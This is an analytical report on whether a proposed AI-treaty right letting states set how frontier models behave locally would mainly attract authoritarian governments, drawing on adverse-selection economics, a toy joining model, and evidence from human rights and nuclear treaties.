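# Would a right to set local AI behavior mainly attract authoritarian governments to an AI treaty?

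## What is a right to set local AI behavior, and why would a treaty offer it?

A behavior-setting right is a proposed treaty right that would let a state decide, within agreed limits, how AI models answer and act for users on its territory. No AI treaty in force grants one. The idea belongs with proposed agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few developers in the United States and China build. Several of these agreements would ask most states not to build such models. States rarely give up a technology for nothing, so drafters have to consider inducements, meaning benefits that persuade otherwise unwilling states to join. One candidate is a binding say over how foreign models behave on a state's own territory. The obvious worry is that the right would appeal most to governments that want to censor.

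### The bargain

The usual precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It recognized five nuclear powers. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its civilian plants. In return, the treaty affirmed each member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, promised the exchange of civilian equipment and knowledge, and bound the five nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Nearly every state eventually joined.

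Civilian technology was only part of the attraction. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted inspections, an unprecedented degree of outside control, because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. Governments less alarmed about AI would care more about their sovereignty, and Finke argues that leaving them too little of it makes violations more likely. Finke is mainly thinking of a way to leave the agreement, but the reasoning also applies to anything that gives signatories back some control.

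The nuclear comparison fails in one important way, because a state that buys a reactor runs it, whereas a state that buys access to a frontier model usually gets a service from servers abroad. The developer decides which requests the model refuses, what tone it takes and how it describes a disputed border, and can change any of this overnight. A right to set local behavior would give the buyer some of the control that comes automatically with a reactor.

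A state that built its own model would not necessarily have had that control. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the positions of models with the votes of states in the United Nations General Assembly, and concludes that a domestic firm's model need not reproduce its own government's position. Most governments also do not seem to want full self-sufficiency. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, talk of "AI sovereignty" comes mainly from a wish to manage dependence and to obtain AI that suits local conditions. If that is right, a state could forgo frontier development and still get much of what it wanted, provided somebody guarantees the local behavior of the AI it uses.

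### Whose motives it serves

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the reasons for sharing AI's benefits across borders into three groups. Some advocates want inclusive growth because they fear that, without deliberate effort, the gains will go to rich countries and owners of capital. Others want technological self-determination, which the report defines as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technologies in line with its people's values, needs and strategic interests, free of undue outside influence. Leading AI states may also have geopolitical aims, such as winning partners, gaining market share or making access to AI conditional on joining a safety agreement. The report compares such conditional access to the "grand bargain" of the nuclear field.

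For the state that receives it, a right to set local AI behavior falls under self-determination. A state that joins the treaty gives up the "develop" part of the definition, at least at the frontier, and the right would strengthen the "adopt" and "regulate" parts. The right also addresses a complaint in the GovAI report, that countries without advanced AI may struggle to regulate systems that others build and then deploy inside their borders. The frontier state has a geopolitical motive, since it offers the right in exchange for restraint. The right would do little for growth, except where a model handles the local language so badly that businesses cannot use it.

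But the fit is imperfect. The GovAI discussion of self-determination concerns low- and middle-income countries, while an agreement on frontier AI also needs middle powers. These are states with a sizeable economy or regulatory weight but no frontier developer, and many are rich. Dennis and colleagues list three things that a leading state can share: resources such as computing power and data, access to finished systems, and money. A say over behavior is none of these, though it could be offered along with access. Their warning about dependence also applies to it, because a country that has spent years fitting a foreign model to its schools and courts has more to lose if the supplier withdraws.

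### What existing proposals offer

The proposal closest to the NPT uses access to chips as its inducement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and would stop everyone, including the two leading states. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and monitor those above 10^22, while existing models stayed in use. The team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects nearly all other states to follow the two powers. It mentions offering reluctant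 states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions as the stronger tool. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds asset restrictions and, where other methods fail, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that develop superintelligence. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) also relies on pressure and would have the United States ready to threaten China with trade restrictions.

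Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a research note with a draft treaty for a US-led consortium, covers money and model access in the most detail. It models the consortium on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran early communications satellites. A country outside the consortium would stay in good standing if it trained no model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and did not attack members. In return, it would receive a share of the profits, the ability to buy access to released models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

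Forethought's draft treats limits on the model specification, a developer's written statement of how its models should behave, as a major decision. Such a decision needs two thirds of the votes, which are based on equity, and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them, so the founders could reach two thirds of the votes alone. The plan also divides 5% equally among all countries in good standing, which is less than 0.03% each for some 190 countries, and distributes another 5% by population. Even if those shares carried votes, they would give most countries very little influence over a single worldwide specification and no say over a local version.

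*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, depends on openness between rivals. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a pause in training, after which frontier companies resume work but must publish their algorithms. China's new data centers would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, and the host countries would get payments, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that countries would keep their own domestic regulators but negotiate until their safety rules matched. Local variation in how a model talks to citizens is a separate issue from these safety rules.

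The proposal most similar to a right to set local AI behavior comes from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which suggests that the United States write respect for national sovereignty into the model specifications of American systems, so that rivals have less reason to fear that it would use powerful AI to destroy them. This treats model behavior as something states can bargain over. But the proposal would promise only that American AI will not help to overpower another country, and it is not meant to cover how a chatbot should answer that country's own citizens.

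None of these proposals uses a right to set local AI behavior as its main incentive for joining. Neither does the broader *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), whose three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation. So there is no record of negotiations over such an offer, and any judgment about who would want it has to rest on indirect evidence.

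### How developers set local behavior

A model's default behavior is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else. Localization changes that default for one country, to suit its language, law, culture or politics, without training a new model from scratch. The treaty would bind governments, so a frontier state would have to require its developers to apply another member's rules to users in that member's territory. Developers already routinely sort users by country. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all closed to users in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

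The deepest method is further training, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Singapore's SEA-LION v2 is a well-documented case. According to Chavez (2024) in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, SEA-LION's developers started with Llama 3, an open-weight model, meaning that Meta had published its trained parameters for anyone to run and alter. They trained it further on text in Southeast Asian languages, then taught it to follow instructions in those languages.

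Standing instructions are a cheaper way to change a model's behavior. The operator puts text before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and the model takes it into account in each reply. A few lines can quickly change what a model tells very large numbers of people. In May 2025, for example, somebody at xAI changed the instructions for Grok, its chatbot, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The company called the change unauthorized and reversed it.

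Filters work outside the model, on the request before it reaches the model or on the answer before the user has read it. In 2024 Google blocked many election questions to Gemini, in India and elsewhere, and sent users to its search engine instead. In early 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek saw an output filter replace partly written answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings with refusals.

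A notice tells the user about the behavior without changing it. For example, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that where the law forces ChatGPT to omit something, the response will state what type of information is missing and why.

Article II of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts post-training among the "methods used to create frontier models" but excludes prompting, because prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. Under similar wording, the rules on model-building methods wouldn't apply to a state that added its own standing instructions, but they might apply to one that wanted further training. Patell and Guest also note that training a model to follow its specification sometimes fails, so even a state with a clear right to set a rule could get a model that occasionally breaks it.

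### Four kinds of content

How a government would use the right depends on what the right covers. The mildest part is language and manners, such as dialect, forms of address and the examples a tutor uses in class. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats local languages, values and cultural priorities, which it calls "normative alignment", as one of the four pillars of AI sovereignty. Chavez reports that SEA-LION's developers complained of a "West Coast American bias" in American models.

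Compliance with ordinary law covers areas such as privacy, defamation, consumer protection and the sale of medicines. A tenant in Lyon who asks about an eviction needs French law, and a model that answers from Californian law causes unintended harm. Public-interest rules go beyond the laws that apply to everyone and protect particular people or processes. Child protection is the clearest example. A state might bar sexual role-play with minors, or require a model to give a local crisis line to a teenager who mentions suicide.

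The dispute is over political speech, which includes model output about the government, the opposition, national history, contested territory, and religion where it is a public issue. Chinese law requires chatbots to adhere to "core socialist" values. Taiwan built its own model, TAIDE, partly to counter Chinese chatbots. So a democracy can also have political reasons to care about the AI output its citizens see.

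These kinds are hard to separate. Chavez describes a model from Taiwan's national academy that, when a user asked about National Day, answered October 1, which is China's. Its makers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to invent facts, though Chinese training data probably contributed. Correcting that date is a matter of language, fact and politics. Criminal law is even harder to separate from politics. Thailand's criminal code punishes insults to the monarchy, and Germany's punishes Holocaust denial. A treaty clause requiring developers simply to obey local law would therefore cover rules on political speech too. Any workable limit has to specify the content itself rather than rely on the legal form of the rule.

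### Which governments count as authoritarian

This report calls a government authoritarian if Freedom House rates its country "Not Free", unless a study uses another measure. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores countries each year on ten questions about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, each worth up to four points. It then uses the scores to rate each country "Free", "Partly Free" or "Not Free". The main alternative is V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks thousands of country experts to rate specific features of political life, combines their answers statistically, and classifies countries as closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies or liberal democracies.

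Both depend on judgment, and critics have questioned the people making those judgments. Freedom House has long drawn much of its funding from the US government, so hostile governments can easily dismiss its ratings. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little of the recent global decline in democracy that appears in expert ratings, and that growing pessimism among the experts might explain the gap. V-Dem researchers disputed this, partly because leaders can seriously weaken a democracy without changing the indicators that can be counted.

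Which governments count as authoritarian depends on the index and its cut-off. In 2021 Freedom House lowered India to "Partly Free", a rating the Indian government rejected, and V-Dem reclassified it as an electoral autocracy. India is therefore authoritarian on V-Dem's scale but not on Freedom House's, so the result of any tally of government behavior that includes India can depend on which index is used. Freedom House's civil-liberties questions also cover free expression and independent media, so a finding that "Not Free" governments censor more is partly true by definition.

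### Three objections

The selection objection is that the right would mainly attract governments that want censorship. Economists call this adverse selection: an offer attracts the parties its maker least wants, because they value it most or hide their intentions. The strength of this objection depends on the marginal states, those that would join only if offered this right, and a simple model of joining can make that dependence exact. The legitimation objection is that governments that now censor on their own authority could say the treaty endorses their right to do so. The third objection is that democracies would not value the right enough to change their decision, so the offer would fail at its purpose.

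Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. If authoritarian governments would sign anyway, for the chips or the money, the right isn't what attracts them, but it could still legitimize their censorship. If the treaty excluded political speech from the right, it would legitimize little, but it might still attract governments that planned to interpret the clause broadly, even while some democracies joined because they valued the same clause. And a right limited to language and manners could be harmless and of no interest to censors, yet still leave a democracy with no reason to give up frontier AI.

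## When does an inducement attract the wrong members?

The logic of the selection objection comes from the economics of used cars and insurance. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when an offer attracts the wrong people, and an AI treaty meets only some of those conditions.

### Cars, insurance and hidden information

The owner of a used car knows whether it is any good and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this can destroy a market. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. If both sides could see a car's quality, many cars would sell. But if they can't, then at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which buyers value at three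 quarters of p, so they won't pay p. Lowering the price only removes the best of the remaining cars, until nothing sells.

Insurance is closer to a treaty, because the party making the offer is the one that lacks information. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) studied insurers who cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. In their model, no single contract for both groups can last, since a rival can always design one that attracts only the low-risk customers. If any stable arrangement exists, high-risk customers buy full cover at a high price and low-risk customers buy partial cover at a low price, so their choices reveal their risk. This leaves low-risk customers worse off without benefiting high-risk ones. If insurers knew everyone's risk, there would be a separate market for each risk level, and all customers would buy full cover.

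### What treaty organizers can and cannot see

Regime type is easy to observe. Negotiators already know, for example, that North Korea is authoritarian. So authoritarian governments could not join an AI treaty unnoticed. Akerlof draws a similar line between his market for lemons and Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. He presumes that both buyer and seller can tell good money from bad, whereas a used-car buyer can't tell a good car from a bad one.

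Two other things do stay hidden: how a government will use the right, and whether it will keep its promise not to build frontier AI. A ministry that asks for control over "harmful content" may have in mind suicide methods or the political opposition, and the next government may read the same clause differently. Signing the treaty is weak evidence that a state will keep its promise. In *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, Solingen (1995) writes that "Iraq is no Costa Rica" to distinguish formal commitment to the nuclear regime from effective commitment.

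Visible differences can also cause trouble if the rules forbid anyone to act on them. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) discusses laws that stop insurers from charging men and women different prices. The insurer knows each customer's sex but has to treat everyone as one pool. A treaty that offers every member the same terms puts its organizers in much the same position. Letting them vary the terms would not always help, though. In one of the paper's numerical examples, everyone buys insurance at a single price of 6.2. Once insurers may price by sex, the price for men rises to 8 and the low-risk men drop out.

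The selection objection holds only if governments that are more eager for the right also tend to do more damage as members. In Einav and Finkelstein's account, selection is adverse when the customers who would pay most for a policy are also the most expensive to cover. But they also cite evidence that cautious Americans are more likely to buy insurance for long-term care and less likely to end up in a nursing home, which they call advantageous selection. Similarly, a government might want a say over local AI because it takes the technology's effects seriously, and such a government might be an unusually reliable member.

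### The joining rule

A state joins if b + v is at least c, where v is the value to its government of the right to set local AI behavior, b is the value of all the other benefits of membership, and c is what the government loses by forgoing frontier AI.

The term b covers chips, money, market access and escape from any penalty for staying out. For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The cost c depends on a government's prospects and beliefs. Finke suggests that signatories' incentives may depend heavily on the capability gap between the leading state and the next, and expects views of AI's risks and benefits to matter too. The cost is high for a government that could plausibly catch up and expects to grow rich by doing so, and close to zero for one with no prospect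 of building a frontier model.

Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) applies a rule of the same form to the NPT. A state signs if the reward is at least its net loss from disarming minus the sanction it would suffer for refusing. The rule sorts states by what they have to give up and doesn't depend on hidden information, since Verdier assumes that everyone knows what each state would lose.

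The rule divides states into those that would join anyway (c is no more than b), those that will stay out regardless (c is more than b + v), and the marginal states in between. The right changes membership only by bringing in the marginal states. States that would join anyway also receive the right, although they didn't need it to join.

### Four invented states

Suppose that b is 3 for all four states. Two of them are capable, meaning that they could build frontier AI if they tried, and each would lose 8 by forgoing it. The other two are not capable and would lose only 2 each. Suppose also, in line with the objection's main premise, that both autocracies (states with authoritarian governments) value the right at 6 and both democracies value it at 1.

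| State | v | c | Without the right (b = 3) | With the right (b + v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable autocracy | 6 | 8 | 3, stays out | 9, joins |
| Incapable autocracy | 6 | 2 | 3, joins | 9, joins |
| Capable democracy | 1 | 8 | 3, stays out | 4, stays out |
| Incapable democracy | 1 | 2 | 3, joins | 4, joins |

Without the right, only the two incapable states join, so the treaty restrains no state that could have built frontier AI. Adding the right brings in the capable autocracy, but the capable democracy still refuses. The incapable autocracy also benefits from the right, though it would have joined without it.

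In this example, the right attracts one autocracy and no democracies, which raises the autocratic share of the membership from one half to two thirds. But it also raises coverage of capable states, the purpose of the agreement, from none to one of two. An inducement can attract autocracies without being a bad inducement, and so far that is the case here. Offering the right only to democracies would restore the even balance but bring coverage back to zero.

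The numbers in the table are invented, so they aren't evidence about real states. The table also treats each state's decision as independent, which is unlikely. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that membership becomes more valuable as the agreement covers more of the world's frontier capacity, so that honest participation is worthwhile only above a certain level of coverage. The capable democracy in the table is 4 short of joining. If it had stayed out mainly for fear of the capable autocracy, that rival's signature might raise b or lower c by enough to make it join. All four states would then be members, half of them democracies. A democracy might also value the treaty less once an autocracy had joined, in which case the table would overstate what the right achieves.

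### Members that cheat

The analysis so far assumes that every member keeps its promise. Let R be the value of a capable state's real restraint, p the probability that it cheats, and D the extra damage it does by cheating as a member rather than building openly as an outsider. The expected gain from admitting the state is (1 − p)R − pD.

If D is zero, admitting a member brings some gain unless it is certain to cheat. A member that cheats most of the time adds little, but it is still better than an outsider that never complies. Membership becomes a net loss only if a cheat does more harm inside the treaty than outside it and p exceeds R/(R + D). With R at 10 and D at 5, the capable autocracy would have to cheat with a probability above two thirds. With D at 20, that threshold falls to one third.

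D could well be large, because a member that cheats still receives the benefits of membership while the other members relax. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and Verdier recounts that its first attempt at a bomb centered on a reactor due for regular international inspection. After Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret program that employed 7,000 people and stayed hidden from Western inspectors for nearly a decade. The AI equivalent would be a secret program running on chips supplied under the treaty.

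A state's temptation to cheat follows from the same terms as its decision to join. Suppose that cheating escapes detection with probability q, and that a state that is caught loses its benefits and pays a penalty s. An honest member ends up with b + v − c. A cheat expects q(b + v) − (1 − q)s. Adapting Verdier's condition, honesty pays if

b + v + s ≥ c / (1 − q).

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the capable autocracy, with b + v at 9 and c at 8, needs a penalty of at least 7 to stay honest. The incapable autocracy needs none, since it has almost nothing to gain by cheating. A capable democracy that joined because somebody raised its b to 7 would need a penalty of 8. A high cost of restraint makes cheating harder to deter, whatever the regime. Verdier likewise concludes that in the NPT, pressure that pulls in more reluctant states has to come with tougher punishment for cheats.

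However, the forum post points out that inspectors will sometimes punish honest members by mistake, so too heavy a penalty makes honest membership worse than staying out. The capable autocracy gains only 1 by joining. If it ran a one-in-five risk of a false finding, it would refuse to join if the penalty were above 5. A penalty of 5 is too small to keep it honest, so only better inspection could get it to both join and comply.

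Poor inspection would also undermine a treaty that offered no right to set local AI behavior. With b at 3, a detection rate of one half and a penalty of only 1, signing and cheating is worth 1 to any capable state even without the right, so the democracy has the same reason to cheat as the autocracy. A larger v makes signing and cheating more profitable, but it also means a state loses more if it is caught, provided that the other members can actually take the right away.

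States keep their treaties most of the time, but this record may be a poor basis for estimating p. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) uses an International Monetary Fund rule that states may choose to accept to show that those that sign may be the ones that would have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. Von Stein's warning still applies especially to marginal states, which needed the inducement to sign, so their compliance could be worse than the historical average.

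Entry conditions that are hard to meet can help separate committed states from less committed ones. Kydd (2001) argues in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* that NATO's demands on Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic identified the more cooperative candidates, because less committed states would not have bothered to meet them. These demands included civilian control of the military and settling disputes with neighbors. An inducement has the opposite effect, making a state's decision to join weaker evidence of its commitment.

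### Harm to users

The term v measures what the right is worth to a government, which may differ from what it is worth to that government's citizens. If the government uses the right to hide news of its own failures, most of the 6 it gains could come at their expense.

Let h be the extra harm to users in each autocracy that holds the right, excluding censorship that would have happened without the treaty. In the example, two autocracies hold the right, and only one of them joined because of it. If both members keep their promises, the right is worth R − 2h. More generally, if n autocracies would have joined anyway for each one that the right brings in, the right is worth R − (n + 1)h.

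With R at 10 and h at 2, the right still does more good than harm in the four-state example. It breaks even when four autocracies would have joined anyway, and does net harm when there are more. If there were thirty, h would have to be below about a third for the right to do net good. So whether the right does net good can depend on states that have no bearing on frontier AI.

This kind of harm is closer to moral hazard than to adverse selection. Einav and Finkelstein distinguish the two, with moral hazard arising when a contract changes the behavior of the people who hold it. For example, an autocracy that would have signed for the chips alone might censor more because the treaty obliges foreign developers to cooperate. Turning away the capable autocracy would not prevent this.

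How R compares with h depends partly on facts and partly on values. Someone who thinks a race to build frontier AI could kill everyone will set R so high that hardly any amount of censorship outweighs it, while someone who considers that danger remote will reject the bargain at a fairly small h. So two people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the offer.

### The price of the capable democracy

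The organizers could instead drop the right and pay the capable democracy to join. If each unit of b costs them as much as it is worth to the state that receives it, the treaty without the right costs 6, or 3 for each incapable state. Adding the right brings in the capable autocracy for another 3, while a separate deal with the capable democracy would cost 8. If restraint by either capable state is equally valuable, the deal with the democracy is better only when the harm to users in the two autocracies totals more than 5. At the earlier figure of 2 each, the harm totals 4, so adding the right is better.

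If every member must receive the same terms, raising b to 8 brings in both the capable democracy and the capable autocracy, because 8 covers each one's cost. The total bill rises from 6 to 32, more than five times the original. Uniform payments therefore don't keep authoritarian governments out, but they do achieve full coverage without the right's harm to users.

Verdier explains that such offers require large concessions because a uniform contract gives every member what the most reluctant one demands. Mexico, Senegal and several other early parties to the NPT would probably have given up the option of building nuclear weapons for much less than the treaty offered. The superpowers dealt with harder cases one at a time. When South Korea wanted to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to cut off supplies to a reactor under construction and promised to keep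 its forces in the country.

Separate deals also allow the two inducements to work together. Without the right, winning both capable states would take 8 each, or 22 in total including the incapable states. With the right, the capable autocracy needs only the standard 3 and the capable democracy needs 7, which lowers the total to 16. The autocracy accounts for 5 of the 6 saved. The right does very little to win over the democracy, so someone still has to provide its 7.

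Payment has a further weakness in a technology race. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a leader that tries to pay a laggard not to race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single advance payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. In the model, sharing technology can succeed where money fails, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. A right to set local behavior seems to have the same flaw as regular payments, because it leaves a state no better able to build its own models if the frontier state later stops honoring the right.

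### What the selection objection needs

The claim that the right would mainly attract authoritarian governments requires two things:

- Authoritarian governments value the right considerably more than democracies do.
- That difference changes decisions, so that a fair number of authoritarian governments are marginal and few democracies are.

To conclude that the right is therefore a bad inducement, a critic also has to show that:

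- The members it brings in leave the agreement worse off than it would be without them. Either they are likely to cheat and do more damage inside than outside, or the extra harm to their users outweighs the value of their restraint.
- The organizers cannot identify the harmful members in advance, or can identify them but have no way to refuse them or offer them different terms.

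## What do earlier treaties show about who joins and who asks for exemptions?

Earlier treaties offer some indirect evidence about which governments would want a right to set local AI behavior. The best studied are the human rights treaties, which many repressive governments joined voluntarily. Their reasons for joining matter because the right would not change the decision of a government that would join anyway, however much that government liked it.

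### Why dictatorships joined the torture convention

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention Against Torture in 1984. Members must make torture a crime and either prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory. Dictatorships with worse torture records join at higher rates, although one would expect governments that torture to stay away. Democracies roughly fit that expectation, since the few with the worst records join at lower rates.

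Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, studied 119 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996, counting any state that did not fill both its executive and its legislature through contested elections. He measured torture with two existing scales, both based on US State Department reports and one also on Amnesty International's. On the three-level scale, no dictatorship that refrained from torture ratified the UN Convention against Torture. Those that tortured occasionally ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year, and those that tortured frequently at 5.8%.

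He attributes both the torture and the joining to having several legal political parties. Where a dictator allows no rivals, open dissent is so dangerous that few people risk it. The regime then needs little torture, and it does not want to weaken the threat by signing a treaty. Legal parties blur the limits of permitted dissent, so more people overstep them and more are tortured. The parties also press for concessions, and signing a weakly enforced treaty is an easy one to make. In Cameroon, average torture under Paul Biya rose from 2.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale after the regime legalized other parties. Chile legalized parties and signed the convention in the same year, 1987.

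To test this, Vreeland estimated how quickly dictatorships signed. Those with several parties signed at 2.1 times the rate of other dictatorships when he controlled only for torture, and at 2.9 times the rate when he added income, population, trade, religion and other controls. With all the controls, the level of torture no longer had a statistically significant effect.

One objection is that closed dictatorships may hide torture better. Vreeland replies that the people who code the scales correct them when past torture comes to light, and that they rarely need to. He also repeated the torture analysis using only dictatorships that had legal parties or later allowed them, where evidence of earlier abuse had a chance to surface. The pattern held, though it was weaker in some tests, and he concedes that he can't rule out hidden torture. The data on signing are also limited, because missing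 figures cut the full analysis to 88 countries, of which 30 signed.

*Divergent Incentives for Dictators* agrees that an opposition party can give a dictator reason both to join the convention and to violate it. It adds that effective courts make a dictator less likely to join, because the dictator must expect judges to enforce the treaty.

Two optional articles of the convention let its committee hear complaints from other states and from individuals. Vreeland found that of 122 dictatorships between 1984 and 1996, 46 signed the convention and 38 ratified it, but only five accepted both articles. An AI treaty could hardly make inspection optional, since a promise not to build frontier AI is of little use if nobody can check it. Compulsory inspection would probably deter some governments that would otherwise sign for show.

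### Signing as a threat

Another explanation is that some dictators sign a treaty because they intend to break it. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, object that Vreeland never explains why opposition parties would press for a treaty that doesn't constrain the government. They also point out that torture and legal parties are so closely correlated that his regressions may not be able to separate their effects.

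In their model, a government and its opposition fight for power. The government's chance of staying in power is t/(t + e), where t is how much it represses and e is how hard the opposition tries to remove it. Repression and opposition both take resources. Governments differ in how much they value office, and the opposition can't observe this directly. Leaders who sign the convention face an added penalty only if they lose power, since they may then be extradited or tried.

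If the penalty is very small, every government signs, and if it is very large, none does. In between, only the governments that most want to stay in office sign, because they plan to repress hard enough to keep power and so rarely expect to face the penalty. The opposition correctly infers from the signature that it will probably lose, and puts less effort into the fight. The model predicts that signatories torture more before signing, stay in office longer and face less opposition after signing.

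Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, treating each leader's time in office as a separate regime. Before signing, eventual signatories scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on one torture scale and about half a standard deviation higher on the other. After controls for torture, income and legal parties, leaders of signatory states had roughly half the risk of losing office at any given point that other leaders had. When the analysis left out leaders who had inherited their country's signature, the risk fell to a little over a third of that of other leaders.

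The evidence on opposition is weaker. Deaths in civil wars dropped in the year after signing, but that result rests on the few countries that were at war when they signed. Riots, demonstrations and other unrest reported in *The New York Times* mostly fell too, though almost none of the changes were statistically significant. Hollyer and Rosendorff also acknowledge a simpler possible explanation for the longer tenures, which is that the toughest leaders would have lasted longer with or without a treaty.

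The model also works only if dictators take the penalty seriously. Its best illustration is Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former ruler, who Britain's highest court ruled could be extradited to Spain on torture charges. British police arrested him in 1998, two years after the data end, so the leaders in the sample signed before that precedent existed.

The finding that worse abusers join more often depends partly on the treaty and the measure of abuse. A follow-up paper, *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2012), examined four agreements across 113 countries. On one index of abuse, autocrats who later ratified had worse records than those who did not for three of the four agreements. On a broader index of political terror, this was clearly true only of the Genocide Convention. The paper also cites two other teams that found no difference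 between the past records of joiners and non-joiners.

Not every repressive government that signs a human rights treaty does so cynically. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons finds that ratification improves practices on average, especially in countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies. She regards governments that ratify and keep abusing rights as exceptions.

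The signaling mechanism is unlikely to matter for an AI treaty, because a government that secretly trained a frontier model would not be telling its opposition anything about its willingness to use force. But the torture convention still shows that dictatorships can join a treaty without much outside reward. Dozens of them joined it with little or no payment, and the follow-up paper cites research that found almost no evidence of outside rewards for ratifying human rights treaties. In the joining rule, domestic gains of this kind count toward b, the value of membership without the right. If these gains are larger, a greater number of authoritarian governments would join anyway, and the right would bring in fewer. However, these governments gave up little when they signed the torture convention, whereas a capable state would give up something valuable by forgoing frontier AI.

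### Did nuclear assistance attract states that wanted weapons?

The nuclear regime did offer material rewards, so it is a better test of whether a treaty's benefits attract members that plan to cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a technical cooperation program that helps states with reactors, medicine, agriculture and, in some cases, parts of the nuclear fuel cycle. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported in 2014 that states receiving fuel-cycle help through this program were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found a similar pattern in 2009 for civilian nuclear deals between two states, particularly when the recipient faced military threats.

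Neither result shows that assistance drew would-be proliferators into the NPT, because both studies examine who pursued weapons, not who joined the treaty. Fuhrmann mainly argues that civilian help leaves a state with trained staff and equipment, which makes a bomb easier and more tempting to attempt when a threat appears later. That would be moral hazard rather than adverse selection. But some governments may already have wanted a bomb and asked for civilian help as cover.

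Nicholas Miller challenged the wider claim in 2017. He found that states with nuclear energy programs had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argued that these programs restrain a country by attracting foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and by making it dependent on suppliers who can cut it off.

Whichever side is right, the danger comes from help that also brings a government closer to the forbidden technology. In an AI treaty, advanced chips would do that much more than a say in how a foreign model answers questions. A government would learn almost nothing about building a frontier model from setting standing instructions or filters. It would learn somewhat more from training the model further, if its own engineers did the work. A government that joined to cheat would therefore have more reason to want the chips than the right to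 set local behavior.

### Democracies ask for more exemptions

The selection objection also depends on the assumption that wanting a national exception is a sign of bad intentions. Treaty reservations provide a way to check this. A reservation is a formal statement, made when a state joins a treaty, that certain provisions will not bind it or will bind it only in part. In 1951, the International Court of Justice accepted reservations to the Genocide Convention, provided they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

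Scholars have disagreed about whether reservations come mainly from countries that take human rights seriously and want to reconcile a treaty with their own laws before promising to obey it, or are mostly a way to claim credit for joining while escaping the obligations. *Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer 2007) tested both views on six core human rights treaties. It counted reservations together with milder qualifications, such as interpretive declarations, and found that liberal democracies had more of them than other countries, as the first view predicts.

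Some democracies have sought exemptions so that they could restrict speech less than a treaty required. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its members to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. When the United States ratified it in 1992, it refused to accept any duty that would restrict free speech. Denmark, Norway and several other democracies rejected the ban on war propaganda.

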